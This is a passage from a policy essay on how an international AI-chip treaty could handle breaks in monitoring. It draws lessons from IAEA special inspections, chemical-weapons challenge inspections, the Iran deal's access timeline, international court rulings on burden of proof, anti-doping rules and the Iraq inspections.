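Inspectors can do much of the work after a break without special powers. INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, lets them use routine inspections to check the location, identity and quantity of declared material and to investigate discrepancies. They can make some of these inspections without notice. Under similar rules, recounting the chips in the storage example would be a routine inspection.

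A visit counts as a special inspection when inspectors exceed their routine allowance or want access to places or information outside the agreed list. The allowance for a sealed store is 50 inspector-days a year, enough for several recounts. But if the contractor in the example said he had taken one container to his own depot overnight, inspectors would need a special inspection to visit the depot.

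Paragraph 73 of the model agreement allows a special inspection on two grounds. The first is to verify a state's special report about a possible loss, which depends on the state filing one. Iran did not file one when the IAEA asked in 2025. The second is that the IAEA considers the state's information, including its explanations, not enough for the agency to do its job. Simpson (2008), in *IAEA special inspections after Israel's raid on Syria*, points out that this wording leaves the judgement to the IAEA.

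Paragraph 77 then requires the two sides to consult "forthwith". If the state objects, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. The Board can end this process early by declaring access essential and urgent, as it did with North Korea.

None of these steps has a limit in hours. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of an ordinary routine visit to a sealed plutonium store. For a special inspection, it gives notice "as promptly as possible" after consultations that have no deadline. Special inspections, which are for serious cases, can therefore be slower than routine ones.

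The host can also delay inspector appointments, since the model agreement gives it 30 days to accept or reject each person the IAEA proposes. A chip treaty should require hosts to approve a standing list of inspectors and issue their visas in advance.

### Why the IAEA rarely asks

Hans Blix proposed reviving this "rarely used power" because inspectors had failed to uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* (1992). The Board reaffirmed the power in February 1992 but said the agency should use it "in rare occasions only".

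The IAEA has publicly invoked its special inspection power twice. Romania asked for an inspection in May 1992 to clear up secret experiments under its former dictatorship, and the IAEA reported the results that September. North Korea refused an inspection in 1993. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) argued that the resulting crisis left the IAEA hesitant to request special inspections elsewhere, even when it had good reason.

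In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, Syria, that it suspected was a nuclear reactor, and Syria then cleared the site. Simpson thought a special inspection unlikely because the evidence came from outside allegations and many Board members distrusted foreign intelligence. She also thought that a request the Board rejected would hurt the IAEA's credibility more than never asking.

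Syria let inspectors visit in June 2008, and they found uranium particles. It then resisted further access. In the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (November 2010), Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former safeguards chief, called for a special inspection. He argued that the Board's word "rare" meant the need would seldom arise, not that the agency should hold back when it did. The Mail & Guardian reported that his successor, Herman Nackaerts, also wanted to "lower the threshold" for special inspections.

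The IAEA never invoked its special inspection authority in Syria. The Board still found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, after the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Simpson had predicted the agency's behaviour correctly, but Heinonen had reason to worry about the consequences. Syria later offered conditional access to the bombed site but would not discuss inspections at other suspected locations, and UNIDIR reported no further progress by 2020.

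The IAEA has also relied on its ordinary rights in Iran. In February 2026 it asked to check the design of the tunnel complex at Isfahan and count the material inside, according to its June report. Iran refused, so it would probably also have refused the same visit if the agency had called it a special inspection.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory to resolve a concern about compliance. The member sends its request to the Director-General of the treaty's inspectorate and to the 41-member Executive Council at the same time.

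The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 governments, decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The requesting government and the one facing inspection cannot take part in the decision. A government that abstains or misses the meeting in effect votes to let the inspection go ahead.

| Latest time | Step |
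|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 12 hours after the Council receives it | The Council's chance to block it ends |
| 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | The host learns which site they will inspect |
| 12 hours after they arrive | The host starts recording vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 hours after they arrive | Talks at the point of entry over the site's boundary end |
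| 36 hours after they arrive | The host has brought them to the boundary |
| 108 hours after they arrive | The host gives them access inside |

If inspectors arrive exactly 12 hours after the host learns the location, they must be inside within five days of that notice. They can then stay for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

Chips could be smuggled out during those five days. Inspectors at the boundary may search departing goods vehicles, but not people or private passenger cars. That exemption makes some sense for a chemical plant, but a car boot can hold dozens of H100 cards. The draft by Scher and colleagues sensibly allows searches of both people and vehicles.

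No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, despite many accusations. In October 2021, for example, 45 governments used the convention's clarification procedure to send Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The procedure gives a government ten days to reply. The 45 governments did not go on to request an inspection.

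An accuser takes several risks by requesting an inspection. It has to explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The accused state may clean up the site before inspectors enter and then present their findings as proof of innocence. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The Council can examine whether the request was abusive and whether the accuser should pay for the inspection. Each year without a request makes the first one a bigger diplomatic event.

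The lack of requests could mean that the threat of inspection deters cheating, as defenders of the system can argue, or that cheats have concluded nobody will ever request an inspection. Over the same years, the inspectorate carried out thousands of routine inspections, which don't require one government to accuse another.

### The 24 days in the Iran deal

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers gave the IAEA a procedure for seeking access to places Iran had not declared. The agency first had to tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for an explanation, a step with no time limit. If the answer was inadequate, the agency could request access in writing, and a time limit ran from that request.

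1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the concern.
2. If they failed, a Joint Commission had up to seven days to advise on what Iran must do, by consensus or by at least five votes.
3. Iran then had three days to do it.

The Commission's eight members were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the European Union. Iran had a vote but no veto. The United States and the four European members could supply the five votes needed without Russia or China. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the Europeans had only four votes and would have needed a fifth from Russia, China or Iran. Drafters who rely on a coalition to outvote a host should plan for a coalition member leaving.

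Critics thought 24 days was far too long. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, compared it to giving a drug dealer 24 days' notice of a search. US Senator Chuck Schumer accepted that inspectors could probably still detect radioactive material after 24 days, but thought Iran could hide weapons work that left no radioactive trace.

The Obama administration replied that uranium is very hard to clean up and that the deal set a time limit on disputes that could previously go on indefinitely. Events in 2020 support the point about uranium. Iran kept inspectors out of two undeclared places for more than six months, and the samples they eventually took still contained uranium particles. Schumer's objection still stands because it concerns work without nuclear material.

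Schumer's objection applies to AI chips, because a room that held 200 borrowed chips has no radioactive dust for inspectors to find once the chips are gone. The delay would also give a host time to do a lot of computing. At the rate assumed earlier, the 2,000 chips in the storage example would together pass the MIRI draft's threshold for a banned training run about half a day after the 14 days of talks ended.

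The argument for some limit still applies to chips, but each step could take hours instead of days. If the talks took 14 hours, the vote took seven and the host's preparations took three, inspectors would be inside in one day.

### When the host has a vote

A chip treaty could require council approval for each inspection, let inspections proceed unless the council blocks them, or make inspections automatic after a break. The choice matters most when the host sits on the council.

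| Rule | If the United States and China are the only members | In a larger council |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed, by consensus | The host can stop the inspection alone | Any member can stop it |
| Approval needed, by majority | The host can stop it alone, since one vote of two is not a majority | The host needs enough allies to deny a majority |
| Inspection unless three-quarters block it | The host needs its rival's vote to stop it | The host needs a large blocking coalition |
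| Automatic after a break | Nobody votes | Nobody votes |

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the first rule. Barring the host from voting would help in a larger council, but in a council of two it would let the rival decide alone, in effect giving each power an unlimited right to inspect the other.

The second rule has a similar effect in a council of two. Blocking an inspection would take both votes, and the government that requested it would be unlikely to vote against it. China or the United States could use this right to harass the other's data centres with repeated requests. A yearly limit on requests would contain the problem, and so would making a government pay for requests that the inspectorate judged abusive.

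States outside the council would also have less protection than its members under this rule. The United States and China could together shield an ally from inspection, or choose not to block even a frivolous request against a third country.

The automatic rule fits custody breaks best because the trigger is an observable event. Inspectors would go to the site after a camera failed or a seal broke, whether or not any government suspected cheating. Nobody would have to reveal intelligence or make an accusation, which removes two of the main reasons governments have avoided challenge inspections. A friendly council member also could not protect the host from inspection.

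The trigger for an inspection should include a missed signal as well as the host's own notice, or a host could avoid inspection by staying silent. It should not depend on the apparent cause of the break, because a host could then blame every break on a power cut.

Automatic visits could be numerous. If 1 per cent of the roughly 27,900 seals that the IAEA verified in 2021 had failed, inspectors would have had to make about 280 follow-up visits. A resident inspector could handle most of them, with a larger team needed only when chips were missing or many were involved. These visits should not count towards the MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each state.

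An automatic rule cannot easily apply to places that the treaty does not already cover. In the storage example, it would let inspectors into the store but not the contractor's depot. To enter the depot, inspectors would need an inspection that proceeds unless the council blocks it. The two rules work well together because the recount at the store might produce the evidence that justifies inspecting the depot.

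Under any of these rules, the host can still keep inspectors out. A deadline makes it clear that the host has refused and when, but the treaty must separately specify what a refusal proves.

### Counting chips without exposing secrets

A host may have good reasons to limit what inspectors see, because a working data centre could contain unreleased AI models, customers' data or military projects. Managed access lets the host hide these while inspectors still carry out the inspection.

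Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can, for example, remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit certain rooms to individual inspectors. It can also let inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering every one. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way.

The nuclear model agreement lets a state request a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves the area without needing to watch the step. A chip host could similarly keep inspectors out of a secret server room if they could check every chip at the room's entrance.

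In the storage example, this would be fairly easy because the chips are switched off and in boxes. The host's staff could open the two containers in front of inspectors, cover any customer labels and bring out the chips one at a time. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers with the register. The host's staff would then run a short test to show that each chip worked, since a replica could carry a copied number. Under the nuclear model agreement, inspectors likewise cannot operate a facility themselves and must ask its operator to act.

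At a running data centre, the host could cover cables and screens and turn off displays. It should not erase records of what the chips were doing, because the standstill requires it to preserve them. A sealed copy could stay on the host's premises until both sides agreed how to examine it. The IAEA does something similar with sensitive design information, which it can study in the state concerned without taking a copy away.

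Sampling needs more caution because it can miss a small number of replicas. If 5 of the 200 chips in the suspect containers were replicas, testing 20 at random would give inspectors only about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would need to test 90 for a 95 per cent chance, so they might as well test all 200. Sampling is more useful for the 1,800 chips behind intact seals.

The host should also supply a written account of what happened while monitoring was down. An article in Lawfare recommends that US negotiators demand this from Iran, along with a full accounting of its remaining material and new inspection powers. Inspectors can then compare the host's account with what they find.

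### What inspectors can report

After a custody break, an inspection can produce four main results.

- **All accounted for.** Inspectors have found every chip on the register, and their checks show no sign of substitution or tampering. This result does not cover what happened during the break.
- **Some missing.** Inspectors cannot find a stated number of chips. Their report should give the serial numbers and computing capacity of the missing chips, as well as any explanation the host offers.
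- **Present but possibly altered.** The number is right, but a chip has a damaged casing, fails a test or shows signs that someone may have changed its security features. Inspectors should keep it separate and under seal until specialists can examine it.
- **Access too limited to say.** Inspectors could not see enough to reach any of the other results. The report should state which checks they could not do and whether the obstacle was danger, secrecy or a refusal.

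One visit can produce several of these results, so inspectors should report on each container separately. They might find all 100 chips in one container and only 40 in the other. A single result for the whole store could hide the loss or cast doubt on 1,800 chips that nobody had touched. The IAEA already reports by accounting area, stating how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

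The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their work. A chip treaty should require the same assessment with every inspection result. Otherwise, a report that inspectors found no missing chips could mean either that they counted all 200 or that the host opened only one container.

Inspection reports also need deadlines. After a challenge inspection, the team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base and a final report within 30 days of the inspection's end. A chip count could be ready much sooner. Inspectors should report any shortfall the same day, even if tests for tampering take weeks, because someone may already be using the missing chips.

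## Who must prove what, and when does refusal count as a violation?

Inspectors might find all 200 chips in the two containers but be unable to tell where the chips were during the nine days, or the host might never let anyone open the containers. When the evidence can't settle whether there was a violation, international courts rule against the accuser unless a special rule says otherwise. A case about a minefield shows how this works when the accused state controls nearly all the evidence.

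### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in a channel off the Greek island of Corfu. The British navy had swept the channel two years earlier and found it clear. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers cut loose 22 more mines. Britain sued Albania, arguing that it had laid the mines, had let Yugoslavia lay them, or had at least known about them.

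The International Court of Justice (1949), the UN's court for disputes between states, did not establish who laid the mines. It found no evidence that Albania had done so. The case against Yugoslavia depended largely on a naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, and the Court wanted more certainty before accepting such a serious charge.

Britain won on the question of whether Albania knew of the mines. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters neither proved this knowledge nor shifted the burden of proof. But Albania could not simply reply that it knew nothing. It had to explain, up to a point, what it had done to find out. Because Britain could not collect evidence inside Albania, it could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

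Albania had been watching the channel closely, and its guns had fired towards two British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts thought the minelayers would have spent at least two hours in waters that Albanian lookout posts overlooked. After the minefield was found, Albania protested about the British minesweepers but did not complain that someone had mined its waters. It also opened no inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying, and held it responsible for failing to warn shipping.

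Under the same approach, a rival could not win a chip case merely because the store was on the host's territory. It would need facts comparable to those in the Albanian case, for example that the guards walked past the two containers every day, that the host complained about intrusive inspectors without mentioning the seals, or that nobody ever questioned the contractor. Even then the rival might fail, because outsiders could reconstruct little of what happened in a dark warehouse, whereas the Court could study a coastline and work out how long it took to lay a minefield.

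Later rulings have strengthened the duty to cooperate but have not generally shifted the burden of proof. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the Uruguay River, Argentina argued that Uruguay should have to prove the mill harmless. The Court disagreed, but added that a state should supply relevant evidence in its possession. A ruling later that year concerned a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. Guinea did not have to prove that Congolese officials had skipped a required procedure, because officials who had followed the procedure could easily have produced a document to show it.

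A 2022 ruling by the International Court of Justice involved facts closer to a custody break. The Court had already found that Uganda failed in its duty to prevent abuses in the Congolese district of Ituri while occupying it. When the Court set compensation, it required Uganda to show that a given injury in Ituri had not resulted from that failure. A chip treaty could apply the same reasoning to a host that had failed to keep watch over its chips.

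The Court has been much more timid in responding to refusals. In the Corfu case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, which ended in 2007, Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes on security grounds. The Court did not order Serbia to produce the full text and did not openly hold the gaps against it. If a chip treaty has no rule on refusal, a host that refuses to open its containers can reasonably expect a tribunal to be just as cautious.

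### Where to put the burden

If a treaty puts the whole burden of proof on the accuser, most custody breaks will go unresolved. But even an innocent host cannot prove that its chips sat idle, so if the host bore the whole burden, every power cut would lead to a finding against it, even if a rival had arranged it.

Anti-doping rules in sport avoid both results. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which applies from January 2027, requires an anti-doping body to prove its case to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel, a standard higher than a balance of probability but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Code presumes that the laboratory stored and tested the sample properly. An athlete can overturn this presumption by proving that the laboratory broke the rules and that the error could reasonably have caused the positive result. The anti-doping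 body must then prove that the error did not cause the result. The burden shifts in the same way after certain errors in collecting or handling a sample, but not after most other procedural mistakes.

The burden falls on the anti-doping body because its side had custody of the sample. With chips, the host has custody, so the same logic puts the burden on the host when its guards, doors or power supply fail. But the host should not bear the burden when the inspectorate caused the break, for example by fitting a seal badly or letting a camera's battery run down. The host should still have to open the containers after such a break, but it should not lose the case if doubts remain.

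A staged rule for the storage example could work like this:

1. The inspectorate proves the break. It can do so from its own records of the dark feed and the broken seals.
2. The host produces the chips, its logs and an account of what happened. Any chips it cannot produce or explain count as unaccounted for, and the treaty treats them as available for prohibited use.
3. If the host's account could reasonably be true, the inspectorate must disprove it before anyone can find that the host misused the chips.

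Lawyers distinguish between a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade. The host can fairly bear both duties for where the chips are now, because it can show them to inspectors. But it should only have to produce whatever evidence it has about what the chips did last week.

| Inspection result | Accuser must prove diversion | Host must prove everything | Burden moves in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
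| 60 chips missing, host blames a thief | Host wins unless the accuser disproves the theft | Host loses | Host must prove what became of the 60, or they count as unaccounted for |
| All 200 present, past use unknown | Host wins | Host loses | Host hands over its records, then the accuser must prove misuse |
| Containers kept shut | Host wins | Host loses | Host has broken its duty to open them, and the 200 count as unaccounted for |

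The staged rule would still miss some violations. A host that borrowed the chips, returned them and kept consistent false records would probably pass the third step. The alternative is to find hosts in violation whenever they can't prove they did nothing wrong, and few governments would sign a treaty with that rule.

### Refusal as an offence of its own

Baker and colleagues describe two responses to a host's refusal of access. One is to find that the host breached its duty to give access, which takes almost no inference because inspectors asked and the host refused. The other is to presume diversion, which means guessing what inspectors would have found. The IAEA's Board based its non-compliance finding against North Korea on the first, narrower ground.

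Under anti-doping law, too, an athlete who refuses to give a sample "without compelling justification" commits a violation, and nobody has to show that the athlete took anything. Under the Code in force since 2021, the usual ban for refusing is four years, the same as for deliberately using a steroid. An athlete who has taken steroids therefore cannot expect a shorter ban by refusing the test. A chip treaty would also need to penalize refusal as heavily as the violation it might conceal.

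The World Anti-Doping Agency also distinguishes refusing a test from missing one. Refusal implies intent, but an athlete can miss a test through carelessness, so a violation requires three missed tests or incorrect location reports within twelve months. A host whose staff arrive six hours late with the keys has not refused an inspection, but if this happens at every inspection, the treaty should eventually treat it as refusal.

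### Filling the gap with other facts

Trade officials face the same difficulty when they investigate dumping, which roughly means exporting goods at a lower price than they sell for at home. The best evidence is in the exporter's books, which the exporter may not want to open. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Anti-Dumping Agreement lets officials decide on "the facts available" if a company refuses access, fails to provide necessary information within a reasonable period, or significantly impedes the investigation.

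An annex to the agreement sets out the procedure officials must follow. They must specify in detail what information they want and warn the company what will happen if it does not reply. If the company has done its best, they cannot reject its information merely because it is imperfect. When they reject evidence, they must give reasons and let the company explain. They must use second-hand information with "special circumspection" and, where practicable, check it against independent sources. Under the agreement, a company that withholds information may end up with a worse result than if it had cooperated.

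This rule is for replacing missing information, and the decision can still go in the company's favour. In a 2014 dispute over Indian steel, the WTO's appeal judges interpreted a similar rule on subsidies. They held that investigators need facts that reasonably replace the missing ones and cannot rely on the lack of cooperation alone.

For the two shut containers, the available facts would include the electricity readings, records of vehicles leaving the site, statements from the guards and the register. The last verified entry in the register shows 200 chips in those containers, so a host could refuse inspection and then argue that the available facts prove the chips are there. The treaty should therefore provide that a verified count stops being evidence of presence when a break begins, but only for the chips that the break affects.

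Errors also do less harm in trade law. If officials get a dumping case wrong, an importer pays too much duty for a while. If an inspectorate wrongly finds diversion, the finding may lead to sanctions or, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, help to justify a military strike. The "facts available" method is therefore much better suited to finding that chips are unaccounted for than to finding that a government took them.

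### Governments that block end-use checks

The US Bureau of Industry and Security sends officers abroad on end-use checks to confirm that exported goods are with the right buyer and being used as intended. In some countries, including China, the government has to arrange these visits and can block a check by doing nothing. US export officials have set deadlines to address this problem.

In an October 2022 memorandum, the bureau adopted a two-step policy, described in Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022). If the foreign government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days after the request, the bureau would put the company on the Unverified List, which restricts what it can buy without a licence. After a further 60-day process, the bureau could add the company to the Entity List, and its suppliers would then need licences that officials often refuse.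 For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days began on the day of the memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) quotes the bureau's reason for the policy, which was that a blocked check may leave a company at "significant risk" of activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. The bureau did not claim that these companies had diverted anything. The policy therefore presumes a risk, which falls between presuming a procedural breach and presuming diversion. This approach suits unaccounted-for chips well because a government that cannot carry out a check can impose restrictions without accusing anyone.

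The listing was also reversible. In the rule that added 31 Chinese companies to the Unverified List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) removed nine others because it had verified them. In December 2022 it removed about 25 more after China allowed checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not. This is some of the better evidence that a fixed deadline with a known consequence can persuade a government to allow inspections. However, the Chinese companies wanted American goods, so their government had a commercial reason to cooperate, while a government hiding chips would have something much more valuable to protect. It is also unclear whether the bureau still applies the two 60-day periods in late 2026.

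The policy unfairly penalises a company for what its government fails to do. A chip treaty mostly avoids this problem, because the state that refuses also bears the consequences. But the American periods are too long to copy, because in 120 days, at the rate assumed in the storage example, 200 chips could perform about 8 × 10²³ operations, just short of the threshold for a banned training run.

### How much a refusal proves

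How strongly a refusal suggests diversion depends more on how often honest hosts refuse than on how often cheating hosts do. A calculation with invented but plausible numbers illustrates this.

If the host is violating the treaty in 5 per cent of 1,000 serious custody breaks, there are 50 violators and 950 compliant hosts. If 80 per cent of the violators refuse inspection, 40 of them do. The table shows what the inspectorate can then infer from a refusal.

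| Share of compliant hosts that refuse | Compliant hosts refusing | Violators refusing | Chance that a refusing host is violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| 10% | 95 | 40 | 30% |
| 40% | 380 | 40 | 9.5% |

In the middle row, a refusal makes a violation about six times as likely, which is a good reason to investigate. But seven out of ten refusing hosts are innocent, so a treaty that presumed diversion whenever a host refused would be wrong about most of them. A violation becomes more likely than not only if fewer than about 4 per cent of compliant hosts refuse. For 95 per cent certainty, no more than about one compliant host in 450 could refuse.

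The result also depends on the prior chance of a violation. If the host has had a string of unexplained failures and that chance is 20 per cent, a refusal in the middle row raises it to 67 per cent. The assumed share of violators who refuse could also be too high, because a host that has already put borrowed chips back has little reason to refuse a count. If only 30 per cent of violators refused, the chance of a violation after a refusal in the middle row would be about 14 per cent instead of 30 per cent.

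Admitting inspectors is also evidence of compliance. In the middle row, 855 compliant hosts and 10 violators let inspectors in, so the chance that a host is in violation falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent once it admits them, before they count any chips.

Managed access, which lets hosts hide secrets while inspectors count the chips, makes refusal stronger evidence of a violation and moves it from the bottom row of the table to the top. If hosts had to show inspectors either everything or nothing, 40 per cent of honest hosts might refuse because they have secrets near the chips, and a refusal would mean very little. With managed access, most of them would no longer need to refuse, and the refusal rate among honest hosts might fall to 2 per cent. Violators would still refuse about as often as before, because hiding secrets doesn't help a host whose containers hold only 140 chips.

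Any presumption should therefore depend on what the inspectorate offered. A host that rejects full access but proposes a workable alternative has not refused, whereas one that turns down every form of managed access has given the inspectorate good reason to suspect it. Even then, the chance that the suspicion is correct is 68 per cent on these numbers, which would satisfy Carlson's "more likely than not" test, but probably not an anti-doping panel, and certainly not the Corfu judges.

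The two approaches also support each other. If refusal were a procedural offence, an honest host with a minor embarrassment to hide would rather admit inspectors than be penalised, so the refusals that remained would be stronger evidence of diversion.

### Iraq's missing bombs

Iraq is the best-known case in which a state had to prove that it no longer had something. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Inspectors left in 1998 with many questions unanswered. In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a final chance. Resolution 1441, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), gave Iraq 30 days to file a complete declaration. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure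 to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

Iraq delivered its declaration of some 12,000 pages on time, but most of the pages were reprints, Hans Blix told the UN Security Council in January 2003 (*An Update on Inspection*, Blix 2003). Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN's inspectorate for chemical and biological weapons and missiles in Iraq. He also reported that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s, while an Iraqi air force document put the number dropped at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

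Iraqi officials thought they deserved the benefit of the doubt. Blix replied that his inspectors presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none, and that "Presumptions do not solve the problem." Iraq had to produce the weapons or credible evidence that they no longer existed.

*Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), by UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate for Iraq, sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do to resolve each one. This was partly to protect Iraq from inspectors who might respond to each answer with a new demand.

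Iraq had difficulty proving its account because it said it had secretly destroyed many of the weapons in the summer of 1991, along with most of the paperwork. Inspectors watched it dig up the remains of R-400 bombs that it said had contained biological agent. The fragments showed that Iraq had destroyed a large number of the bombs, but not how much agent had been inside. Access was no longer the main obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites in under four months, but the list of unresolved questions was as long at the end as at the beginning.

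The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, the day before the American-led invasion. In his last briefing in June, Blix warned the Council against assuming that "something exists just because it is unaccounted for", according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). American intelligence had made much the same mistake. Its classified estimate of October 2002 put Iraq's chemical weapons stock at up to 500 tonnes. That figure rested largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on its factories' capacity, but the document did not make clear how much depended on the gaps.

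After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible signs that Iraq had made chemical munitions since (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). The group found only a small number of old, abandoned munitions. American soldiers came across about 5,000 between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991, according to a 2014 investigation by The New York Times. So some of the unaccounted-for weapons did exist, but they were forgotten leftovers rather than the arsenal governments had feared.

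Saddam Hussein's behaviour had also misled people. Charles Duelfer, who wrote the report, said Saddam wanted the world to think he had more weapons capability than he did (PBS, 2004). In the table's terms, Iraq was a largely compliant host with strong reasons to act like a violator. A government might likewise want its rivals to believe it has a few thousand spare chips.

There were good reasons to put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had run the programmes, lied about its biological weapons until 1995 and destroyed its own evidence. If the burden had been on the inspectors, Iraq could have kept everything they failed to find. The error came afterwards, when governments treated Iraq's failure to prove its case as proof of the opposite. Iraq had failed to account for 6,500 bombs, for example, but it did not have them.

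A chip treaty's findings should distinguish chips that are unaccounted for from chips that were diverted. If a host cannot explain 60 chips, the council should record them as unaccounted for and restrict the host accordingly. It should record a diversion only if there is evidence of one. Inspectors should also check the records before they search for the chips. The gap in the bomb count came from comparing two Iraqi documents, and either could have been wrong. If a chip register listed the same tray twice, it would show a shortage that no inspection could resolve.

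### What should excuse a host

International law already excuses a state that could not perform its duties because of force majeure. The articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, give the standard definition: an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes performance materially impossible. A state cannot use the excuse if it caused the situation or had accepted the risk.

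Few camera failures would qualify as an excuse, because power cuts are foreseeable and a host can buy batteries. This matters less if an innocent break leads only to an inspection, since the host then needs no excuse for the break itself, though it still needs one for failing to report the break, preserve the scene or let inspectors in.

An arbitration between France and New Zealand shows how such an excuse can expire. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour. France later agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific atoll for three years, but flew one home early for urgent medical treatment without New Zealand's consent. In 1990 the tribunal rejected force majeure as an excuse, because keeping him there would have been harder but not impossible. It excused the flight on grounds of distress, since his health appeared to be in danger. But it found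 that France had broken the agreement by failing to send him back once he was well enough.

The same approach would suit a warehouse fire. The fire excuses the host for keeping inspectors out while the building burns, but not a month later. The host should have to show what prevented it from meeting each missed duty and when that obstacle ended.

If another state's attack caused the break in custody, it may matter whether that state is among those demanding an answer. Iran complained that one of its attackers was also leading the demands for access, and older case law gives this complaint some support. In 1927 the ICJ's predecessor held, in a dispute over a factory at Chorzów in what is now Poland, that a state cannot rely on another's failure to perform if its own illegal act prevented the performance. A chip treaty could apply this rule narrowly. A state that bombed a store should not benefit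 from a presumption about the chips inside it, but the inspectorate and every other party should keep their right to an answer.

Sabotage by persons unknown is harder to judge, because a host that wanted to take 200 chips could disable its own cameras remotely and blame a foreign intelligence service. The Corfu judgment suggests a workable test, which is to look at what the host did next. A government that believes someone has attacked its chip store will normally report it at once, preserve the damaged equipment, question the staff and invite inspectors in. Albania took no comparable steps, and its inaction helped to prove the case against it. The host should not have to identify the saboteur, but it should have to show, on a balance of probability, that something outside its control interrupted the custody record.

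Protecting real secrets can justify a different kind of inspection, but not a refusal to be inspected. The anti-doping exception for a "compelling justification" is a good model if the treaty adds examples. A credible danger to inspectors' lives would excuse a refusal, but a classified project would not if the inspectorate had offered managed access. Otherwise the host could block inspection of any container by putting something secret next to it.

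### What should clear a host

Rebuttal evidence is strongest when it existed before the dispute and someone other than the host has a copy. Blix gave Iraq a list of such evidence, including budgets, letters of credit and shipping documents. He reasoned that a government with a well-organised bureaucracy rarely destroys every trace of a large activity. The table applies that idea to the storage example.

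| The host's claim | Evidence that should count | Evidence that should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are all here | The chips, with matching serial numbers and a successful test of each one | Photographs of closed containers |
| A fire destroyed 40 chips | Remains that inspectors can count | A statement that the host cleared away the debris |
| A power cut stopped the cameras | The grid operator's record of the outage | The contractor's word alone |
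| The chips stayed switched off | Electricity readings, network logs stored off site, separate interviews with guards | A summary that the host wrote afterwards |

Electricity readings could be particularly useful. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 200 of them running at full power for nine days would use about 30,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what three American homes use in a year. A storage warehouse could not easily hide that much use from its meter. A flat reading would show that nobody ran the chips in the warehouse, but it would not rule out their use elsewhere.

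The treaty should allow incomplete evidence from a host that has done its best, as the WTO rules require. It should also state in advance what will settle each common type of claim, as UNMOVIC tried to do, so that neither side can change the standard after seeing the evidence.

Witnesses can fill some of the remaining gaps if they are free to talk. Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without an official present and to take them and their families abroad. Blix still doubted what he could learn from people who lived under a totalitarian government. A warehouse guard may be less frightened than an Iraqi weapons scientist, but the guard's employer and government both have an interest in what the guard says. Inspectors should therefore be able to choose whom they interview, and should give more weight to details they can check than to a confident denial.

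## How long should the host have to put things right, and what follows if it does not?

The evidence that could clear a host takes time to collect. In the storage example, the host might need weeks to get meter readings from the power company, question the contractor and have inspectors test 200 chips. If 60 of those chips are in someone else's building, they could be training a model during those weeks. A cure period has to give the host time to collect its evidence but still end soon enough to interrupt any such training.

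### What counts as a cure

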